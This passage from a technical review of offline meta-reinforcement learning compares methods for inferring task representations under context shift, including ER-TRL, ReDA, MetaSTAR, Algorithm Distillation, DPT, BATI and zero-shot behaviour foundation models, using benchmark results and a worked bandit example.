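Another approach is to make the behaviour policy hard to predict from $z$. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start from the identity

$$I(z;\pi_\beta) = H(\pi_\beta) - H(\pi_\beta \mid z).$$

The encoder can't change the first entropy, so reducing the mutual information means raising the second. ER-TRL trains a generator to produce realistic actions from a state, a value of $z$ and random noise, while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from stored actions. The encoder's loss is lower when the generated actions are more varied. If $z$ revealed which way the ant ran, nearly all the generated actions would move it in that direction. A loss like FOCAL's keeps the encoder from increasing variety by also discarding information about the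 task.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues tested five methods with both kinds of context in eight environments, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert. Averaging their results for new tasks within the training range gives:

| Method | Buffer context | Online context | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 69.4 | 56.6 | 12.8 |
| FOCAL | 71.5 | 62.4 | 9.1 |
| CSRO | 72.6 | 67.6 | 5.0 |
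| UNICORN | 72.9 | 61.7 | 11.2 |
| ER-TRL | 83.8 | 77.4 | 6.4 |

ER-TRL has the highest average with online context, but it leads by a similar margin with buffer context, so most of its advantage does not come from a smaller gap between the two. CSRO's average fell less than ER-TRL's when the context changed from buffer to online. UNICORN's fell more than FOCAL's, so its robustness to context from other policies did not carry over to context from the agent's own exploration.

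If the entropy term works as intended, it should help most in environments where the experts behave very differently from one task to another. Across environments, the gain from the term correlated with how much the experts' behavior differed between tasks, with a correlation of 0.75 for tasks within the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it. With so few environments, the evidence is only suggestive ($p = 0.058$ and $0.086$).

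Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, study tasks that differ in their dynamics. In their pendulum example, one task has normal gravity and the other has doubled gravity. The stored data come from a policy with a return of 100 under normal gravity and a policy with a return of 50 under doubled gravity. The agent then receives context from a policy with a return of 50 under normal gravity. An encoder that has learned to recognise clumsy control would misidentify the task as doubled gravity, and most of the methods they tested performed poorly.

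Their method, ReDA, trains a model of each task's dynamics and runs an adversarial policy inside these models. The policy is rewarded for producing contexts that make the tasks hard to tell apart, while the encoder is trained to distinguish them. A penalty keeps the policy away from states where the models are unreliable. Jia and colleagues leave out tasks that differ only in rewards because relabelling can handle those.

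ReDA's average return with online context was 3,073 across 21 combinations of robot, physical property and dataset, compared with 2,484 for a similar agent without the added data or separate encoder training. In a further test on six two-legged walker datasets, with context from other policies, the average return was 1,557 without generated data, 1,881 with data from random policies in the learned models, and 2,310 with the adversary. Random policies therefore achieved about 43% of the improvement seen with the adversary.

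### When the encoder is still changing

Context shift is a difference between two contexts that pass through the same encoder. During training, $z$ can also change because the encoder is updated. The same stored context then produces a different $z$, and the policy has to act on values it has not yet learned to use. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call this *task representation shift* in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*.

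Write $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the encoder's output before and after an update, $Z^*$ for the ideal output, and $\varepsilon$ for the improvement that the policy update would bring with the ideal output. Zhang and colleagues show that the return changes by at least

$$\varepsilon - \frac{2R_{\max}L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,2|Z_2 - Z^*| + |Z_2 - Z_1|\,\big],$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to a change in $z$. The last term means that even an update towards the ideal can lower the return if it is too large. The bound is very loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the other constants equal to 1, the factor in front is 20,000, so moving $z$ by 0.005 could in theory cost 100 points, the highest possible return.

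Most methods update the encoder once for every policy update. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating it after every second or third policy update, or two or three times per policy update. The usual schedule did not give the best final performance, and less frequent encoder updates helped in more cases than more frequent ones did. Training the encoder first and then freezing it stops the drift altogether, but in Ant Direction this did worse than continuing to train the encoder alongside the policy.

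These tests show that the training schedule affects the policy. Because they all used buffer context, they don't show whether a better schedule narrows the gap with online context. This drift stops once training ends and the encoder's weights are fixed, whereas context shift begins to matter when the agent starts to explore.

### MetaSTAR's world model

MetaSTAR derives $z$ from a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in the environment. The idea is that predicting the consequences of actions requires knowledge of the task, whoever chose the actions. The model works as follows:

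1. An encoder turns each state and the previous reward into a random latent vector $e_t$, from which a decoder has to reconstruct them.
2. A Transformer, a network that can relate any step of a sequence to the steps before it, processes the latent vectors and actions. At each step, it produces a summary $h_t$ of the history, from which the model predicts the next latent vector and whether the episode will end.
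3. A learned *task token* at the end of the sequence gathers information from the whole history, and a further small network turns the result into $z$.

FOCAL's loss also applies to $z$, to keep the tasks apart.

The world model also generates training data for the actor and critic. It processes eight real transitions from a task, then predicts between one and eight further steps with actions from the current policy. To limit extrapolation error, the critic's loss includes a penalty like CQL's on the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. This part of the method addresses state-action shift, while using the world model to compute $z$ is meant to address context shift.

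### Does the dynamics loss make $z$ invariant?

MetaSTAR's paper gives a bound on how much $z$ can depend on the policy. The argument assumes that $z$ is *calibrated*, meaning that for each task there is a fixed distribution $p(z \mid M)$ to which the encoder's output stays close, whichever policy $\pi$ collected the trajectory $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M,\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z \mid M)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

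It follows that $I(Z;X_b \mid M) \le \varepsilon$, which is the measure of unwanted dependence that was zero for the ant's ideal encoder. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, it also follows that

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(z \mid M,\pi),\, p(z \mid M,\pi')\big) \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi'$ the exploration policy, this bound limits the difference in $z$ that context shift causes. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the two distributions can differ by at most 0.1. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, the largest possible distance, so the bound no longer constrains them.

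The steps after the calibration assumption are sound. The paper claims that training makes this assumption hold because it minimises the dynamics loss, which is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for the next latent vector and the model's prediction of it. But calibration concerns $z$, and in the paper's equations this prediction depends on $h_t$, not on $z$. The dynamics loss would not change if the network that outputs $z$ were replaced with one that recorded only the direction of travel. The appendix acknowledges that calibration requires "a well-specified model and sufficient optimization", but neither condition would make the loss depend on $z$.

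The loss also averages over stored trajectories, but the bound requires calibration for the exploration policy too. A model can predict stored behaviour well and still produce a very different $z$ when the agent explores.

Even without these problems, the loss would stop reducing the KL term too early. MetaSTAR replaces any KL value below 1 with 1 to keep the term from dominating training, so reducing it further doesn't lower the loss. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound on the distance is 1.41, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

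The world model may still produce a better $z$, because the task token uses features that the Transformer learned for prediction. Removing the world-model losses lowered returns in most environments. The argument for invariance has to depend on such results rather than the theorem. In the paper's plots, $z$ also forms clearer clusters for MetaSTAR than for other methods, but Zhang and colleagues found that less distinct clusters can go with higher returns.

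### Five methods with two kinds of context

The MetaSTAR experiments used 30 training tasks and 10 test tasks per environment, with three random seeds. In three of the eight environments, the average returns with buffer context and then online context were:

| Method | Ant Direction | Point-robot, sparse rewards | Cheetah-vel, sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRO | 183 → 149 | 38 → 10 | 260 → 216 |
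| CSRO | 141 → 109 | 13 → 4 | 169 → 137 |
| FOCAL | 194 → 115 | 28 → 5 | 242 → 196 |
| UNICORN | 210 → 140 | 40 → 6 | 238 → 212 |
| MetaSTAR | 236 → 230 | 42 → 21 | 296 → 260 |

The paper's main text gives MetaSTAR's online return in the last environment as 296, but its table shows that 296 is the return with buffer context.

MetaSTAR nearly closed the gap in Ant Direction, where FOCAL lost 41% of its return and UNICORN 33%. The ant's reward at every step depends on its speed in the target direction, so even a run in the wrong direction helps identify the target. FOCAL's and UNICORN's contexts probably contained enough information to find the right direction, but their encoders failed to use it. An encoder that depends less on the behaviour policy is the right kind of remedy for this problem.

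In ordinary cheetah-vel, MetaSTAR's return fell from −33 to −60. By the same reasoning, the gap should have been small, because rewards there are also informative at every step. Returns fell to −57 for FOCAL and CSRO and to −56 for UNICORN, so the world model gave no advantage there. In the environments where a hopping or walking robot's mass and friction vary, MetaSTAR's two returns were within three points of each other.

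The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the encoder, because MetaSTAR has a different critic, trains on imagined data and begins with random actions. Removing the conservative critic without changing the encoder lowered online returns in many environments.

### When the context contains no reward

On the sparse point-robot task, MetaSTAR still lost half its return. Part of that loss would occur with any encoder, because a context that contains no reward can be identical for many different goals.

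Complete invariance to the policy would be harmful. Suppose an exploration policy produces identical contexts in tasks $A$ and $B$, and therefore the same $z$. If $z$ did not depend on the policy, a second policy that did find the goal would also produce that same $z$ in both tasks, so the encoder could not tell $A$ from $B$ under any policy. More generally, if changing the policy can shift the distribution of $z$ by at most $\delta$, the distributions for $A$ and $B$ differ by at most $2\delta$ under any policy. Separating the two tasks completely therefore requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.5.

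A useful $z$ therefore has to depend on the policy in one way, by expressing more uncertainty when the policy has collected less evidence. For a context of transitions $(s_n,a_n,r_n,s'_n)$, the probability of each task should be

$$p(M \mid c) \;\propto\; p(M)\prod_n P_M(r_n,s'_n \mid s_n,a_n).$$

This formula doesn't include the probability that any policy would choose $a_n$, so an action is evidence about the task only through its consequences. For the ant that runs east and earns −1, the formula rules out the east task. For a robot that finds no reward, the formula rules out the goals near the robot's path and leaves the others as likely as before.

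Even this ideal inference does not help much after a few failures. On the sparse point-robot task, one straight run tests only about 13% of the possible goals, so about 75% remain after two failed runs to well-separated points. Choosing the next point from the remaining goals raises the chance of success from about 13% to 17%. A larger improvement requires a wider search, such as BOReL's sweep, or more episodes.

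MetaSTAR's results over a longer adaptation period suggest that it can use additional evidence. In a separate experiment with a slightly narrower range of goals, its average return on the sparse point-robot task was 36 in the fifth episode, while FOCAL and UNICORN were still at 5 and 4, respectively. For test goals near the ends of the semicircle, outside the training range, MetaSTAR reached only 7 in the fifth episode, about the same as the other methods.

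## Sequence models that adapt from their own history

MetaSTAR's Transformer reads a whole sequence of steps but condenses it into $z$ before the policy acts. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a single sequence model, usually a transformer or a recurrent network, takes the agent's history in the new task as input and outputs the next action, while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term *in-context improvement* for the rise in performance as information about the task builds up in the context.

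These models usually train on stored data too. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, arbitrary behaviour policies collect the training data, but the agent gathers its own context at meta-test. Unlike in PEARL, the stored data can keep their order, so a learner's early failures come before its later successes instead of being mixed with them in a shuffled batch.

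### Training on whole learning histories

Algorithm Distillation (AD), the method that Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, makes use of this order:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the source, learns each training task from scratch and saves its whole history, from its first clumsy actions to its last competent ones.
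2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from the steps before it, in windows that span several episodes.
3. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context, acts, and appends each transition to the context.

The source improves over its history, so the transformer can predict the next action accurately only if it learns how behaviour changes after success and failure. At the start, the training contexts also resemble online contexts in the most important way, because neither the source nor the deployed agent has learned the task. After that, the resemblance depends on how well the transformer imitates the source, because its context soon contains only its own actions.

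Laskin and colleagues compared AD with Expert Distillation, which is identical except that its training histories contain only expert behaviour. The first test was a bandit, a task with no states in which the agent repeatedly picks an arm and receives a reward. It had 10 arms and 100 pulls. In training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in one test they favoured even-numbered arms equally often. AD did nearly as well as its source algorithm even after this reversal. Expert Distillation beat random guessing on the familiar kind of bandit but did not learn reliably on either kind.

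The other tests required exploration. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. In this and similar grid worlds, AD eventually matched RL², a recurrent agent that had trained online for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze, AD came within 13% of RL². Expert Distillation failed to explore and learn in most of these environments.

Laskin and colleagues also filled the context with episodes from other policies, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, before the agent began to act in Dark Room. Expert Distillation roughly maintained the performance of the policy it was given. AD improved on every policy until it was close to optimal, and did so faster when the initial policy was better. The episodes came from the source algorithm's histories on held-out tasks, so the test varied the skill of the behaviour policy but not the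 kind of algorithm that produced it.

### A failed pull in a three-armed bandit

A three-armed bandit shows why expert histories prepare a sequence model poorly for a new task. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other two give 1 with probability 0.2. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time. A sequence model trains on an unlimited supply of the expert's histories. In a new task, it has no information about which arm is best, so it picks at random, gets arm 2, and receives no reward.

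In the expert's histories, a failed pull of arm 2 has probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ if arm 2 is the best arm, and $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ if arm 1 or arm 3 is. The model therefore infers that arm 2 is the best arm with probability

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.04 + 0.04} \approx 0.69.$$

The model treats its own choice of arm 2 as an expert's, but that choice was random. Only the missing reward is evidence, so the correct probability is $0.2/(0.2+0.8+0.8) \approx 0.11$.

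Further failures make the error worse:

| Failed pulls of arm 2 | Probability that arm 2 is best, learned from expert histories | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 69% | 11% |
| 2 | 91% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |

A pull of arm 2 counts as 18-to-1 evidence for that arm over either alternative, and a failure counts as only 4-to-1 evidence against it, so each failed pull makes the model more confident in arm 2. This is the confounding behind transition-reward shift. The model has learned its training data perfectly, and its answer of 69% would be correct if an expert had pulled the arm.

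Learning histories avoid the problem if the context goes back to the beginning. The source's first pull is a guess, and each later pull depends on results that are also in the model's context. However, Laskin and colleagues train on windows cut from anywhere in a history, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the context length. A window from late in a history omits the evidence that made the source prefer an arm, so it looks like an expert's history.

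Suppose 90% of the windows start late, when the source always pulls the best arm, and 10% start with its first, random pull. Three-quarters of the windows that open with a failure on arm 2 would then be late ones, where the source keeps pulling arm 2. A model trained on these windows would repeat its first failed choice at least 75% of the time.

Laskin and colleagues did not test for this effect, but they found that AD needed contexts of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. Their explanation is that the context must be long enough to show the policy improving. Short contexts also leave out early evidence, which may be another reason.

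### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) separates the behaviour policy, which collects the context, from the policy the model imitates. Each training example for its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has a context from one task, a separate query state, and the optimal action in that state. The model learns to predict that action from contexts of every length up to a maximum. It never has to predict the behaviour policy's actions, so that policy can be random.

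As with PEARL, the contexts do not need to be in order, so Lee, Xie and colleagues leave out the position markers that transformers normally use. What they require in their theory is that the context be *compliant*, meaning that each action depends only on the current state and the part of the context that came before it. A compliant behaviour policy $\mu$ may learn as it goes, but it can't use private knowledge of the task. For a context $D$ of transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, the probability of task $M$ is then

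$$p(M \mid D) \;\propto\; p(M)\prod_i \mu(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1})\,P_M(r_i,s_i' \mid s_i,a_i),$$

where $D_{i-1}$ is the context before step $i$. The factor $\mu$ is the same for every task, so it cancels. Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that two compliant behaviour policies therefore lead to the same trained model, as long as they can produce the same contexts. In the three-armed bandit, random pulls are compliant, and a DPT trained on them would give the correct probabilities in the table. The expert's pulls are not compliant.

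Online, DPT samples its action from the predicted distribution, so after one failure it would try arm 2 again 11% of the time. Lee, Xie and colleagues show that if the model fits its training distribution perfectly, a slightly modified DPT acts exactly as posterior sampling would. A real network fits common contexts better than rare ones, so the guarantee weakens when the agent's own actions produce contexts that were rare in training. Their paper lists this as one of three sources of mismatch, along with unfamiliar tasks and states.

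The experiments suggest that the weakness did little harm in small environments. In five-armed bandits, with training contexts of up to 500 pulls, DPT matched Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound algorithm online, although it was not trained to explore. A second version was trained on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm. Given stored data, it behaved more like a cautious algorithm that favors frequently chosen arms, which is sensible if an expert collected the data.

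Lee, Xie and colleagues tested DPT on 20 unseen goals in a 10-by-10 version of Dark Room. DPT earned a return of 61.5 when given stored episodes of random behaviour, whose average return was 1.1, and was near-optimal when given expert episodes. AD also did well with expert episodes but did worse than DPT with random ones. Lee, Xie and colleagues explain that AD learns to output a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, which may still be poor if the context shows random behaviour. When run online from an empty context, DPT solved the tasks faster on average than AD and reached a higher final return than RL².

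DPT's training contexts in this environment were random, so they looked little like the purposeful paths it took online. But in both the training and online contexts, no action depended on hidden knowledge of the goal.

Lee, Xie and colleagues also tested a variant of DPT that is directly relevant to replay buffers. They trained an agent with PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, on each of 80 tasks for 1,000 episodes. They then sampled DPT's contexts from the stored episodes and took the action labels from a PPO-trained policy. This variant performed about as well as the original DPT and better than AD trained on the same data, both with stored context and online. Histories therefore don't need to be kept in order in Dark Room, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order because the two methods also learn to predict different actions.

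The sampled contexts are not strictly compliant either. A late PPO policy has learned from episodes that the sample may omit, so its actions reveal something about the goal. This apparently did little harm here, perhaps because the reward in Dark Room has no noise and a single visit to the goal is enough to locate it.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes the same separation more generally: one algorithm collects the context and another supplies the actions to imitate. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025) applies a similar separation at larger scale, to artificial tasks with random transitions and rewards. The drawback of DPT's approach is that it requires knowing good actions for every training task.

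### Inference from consequences alone

Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, address the case where the training contexts are fixed and a different policy collects the context at test time. They argue that most offline in-context methods approximate Bayesian inference under the training distribution, which makes them vulnerable to such a change. Their method, BATI, replaces the learned encoder with a model of the environment and chooses the task representation by maximum likelihood. In general form, such a method computes

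$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_n \log p(r_n, s'_n \mid s_n, a_n, z).$$

This formula, like the one for ideal inference from a context, leaves out the probability of the action. In the three-armed bandit, a failure on arm 2 has likelihood 0.2 if arm 2 is best and 0.8 otherwise, so the method would move on to arm 1 or arm 3. This result follows from the formula, whereas the information-based encoders aim for a similar one through their training losses.

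In Ma and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, BATI outperformed the other methods when the contexts lay outside the training distribution, even when the environment was very noisy. This is the most direct recent test of how in-context agents handle a changed behaviour policy.

Maximum likelihood gives a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty. For example, after one success on arm 2, it selects only that arm, although the arm's probability is only 67%. It also requires a good model of what each action does in each task. Like CORRO's generator, such a model is hard to learn from narrow expert data.

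Other recent methods try to learn more from weak training data, which is a related but separate problem. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) note in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that models like AD inherit the slow improvement of their source, and they let the transformer simulate outcomes before it acts. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) gives better stored actions more weight in training, using a second transformer to estimate how much better each action was than the behaviour policy's average. Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, learn initial value estimates from stored data and update them with online context. Their agent favours actions whose values are still uncertain, so it can recover if poor data made the initial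 estimates wrong.

### Computing $z$ from labelled states

Zero-shot reinforcement learning also uses no learned task encoder. The agent trains on stored transitions without rewards and prepares for many possible reward functions at once. At test time it needs only the vector $z$ that corresponds to the actual reward function. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) describes the usual construction. A network turns each state into a short vector of features $\phi(s)$, and the method assumes that any reward of interest is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$. A second network, $\psi(s,a,z)$, predicts the discounted sum of future features under the policy $\pi_z$. The Q-function for that reward is then $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$, and training makes $\pi_z$ choose actions that maximise it.

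In the standard procedure, someone labels a set of stored states with the new task's rewards, and ordinary linear regression gives $z$:

$$z = \Big(\sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\,r_i.$$

The formula contains no actions, so a misleading direction of travel can't affect the result. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the states vary enough to determine every weight, any stored dataset gives the same $z$. If either condition fails, $z$ depends on which states are in the dataset.

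A robot on a track from 0 to 1 has two features, a constant and its position $x$. The reward is $-(x-0.3)^2$, which a straight line can't represent. If the stored states are spread evenly over the whole track, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.4, so the robot goes left and stops at 0. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the slope is +0.4, so the robot goes right to 1, where the reward is lowest. If they are all at the same position, the regression can't determine the slope.

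Adding features can reduce the first problem. The second is a lack of information, which becomes serious when the agent has to collect the states itself, because its choice of $z$ determines which states it visits and therefore which rewards it observes.

### When the agent gathers the states itself

Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, starts without labelled data and updates the regression after every step. It also keeps a region of values of $z$ consistent with the rewards so far. Near-copies of one state shrink this region in only one direction, whereas they make PEARL's encoder more certain about the whole of $z$. At each step, the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted return under any $z$ in the region. If the reward is lower than predicted, the region shrinks and the agent tries another policy.

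For a version that changes $z$ only between episodes, Rupf and colleagues show that the total return lost over $n$ episodes grows roughly as $d\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes perfect predictions of future features and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. In simulated control tasks that did not fully meet these assumptions, OpTI-BFM identified the task within a few episodes and eventually matched or beat the standard procedure, which used far more labelled data.

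*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with meta-reinforcement learning and then combines the two. Its first test environment, ColorGrid, is a grid in which each cell has a hidden reward. A hidden permutation scrambles the positions the agent observes. With a single permutation, a zero-shot agent that gathered its own labelled states matched one that received a stored dataset, although its performance had barely levelled off after six episodes. When training included several permutations, zero-shot agents failed, because $z$ describes the reward but not how the environment works.

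The combined method, MetaBFM, therefore adds a sequence model that infers the dynamics from the agent's history. On a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements, training under varied wind and gravity without such a model raised the tracking error from 117.2 to 132.7. Adding the model lowered the error to 121.5, removing about 72% of the increase.

MetaBFM also has settings for exploration and for how it uses rewards. It can seek out new states, compute $z$ by regression and act on it, or follow rewards like an ordinary meta-reinforcement-learning agent. On a 5-by-5 ColorGrid with sparse rewards, agents that explored first and exploited later did better than agents that acted on the current $z$ throughout.

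The regression was most useful for goals unlike those in training. In a navigation task with hidden wind, Grigsby and colleagues left one quadrant of goals out of training. On those goals, MetaBFM with regression clearly beat the supervised meta-reinforcement-learning baseline and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had only three. A simulated walker that had received rewards only for walking forward showed the same pattern when it had to walk backward or crouch. But on ordinary walking, regression did noticeably worse than following rewards.

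On five held-out robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, MetaBFM failed in both modes. Grigsby and colleagues then gave the arm a simpler new objective, reaching a hidden target, in all 50 of the benchmark's environments. They placed the targets near positions that the arm had reached during exploration, so its training data already covered the behaviour it needed. Regression kept improving well past the two episodes of a training trial, while success rates in the other modes stayed near chance. The agent could find the right $z$ from states it gathered itself, but only for an objective that its training data covered.
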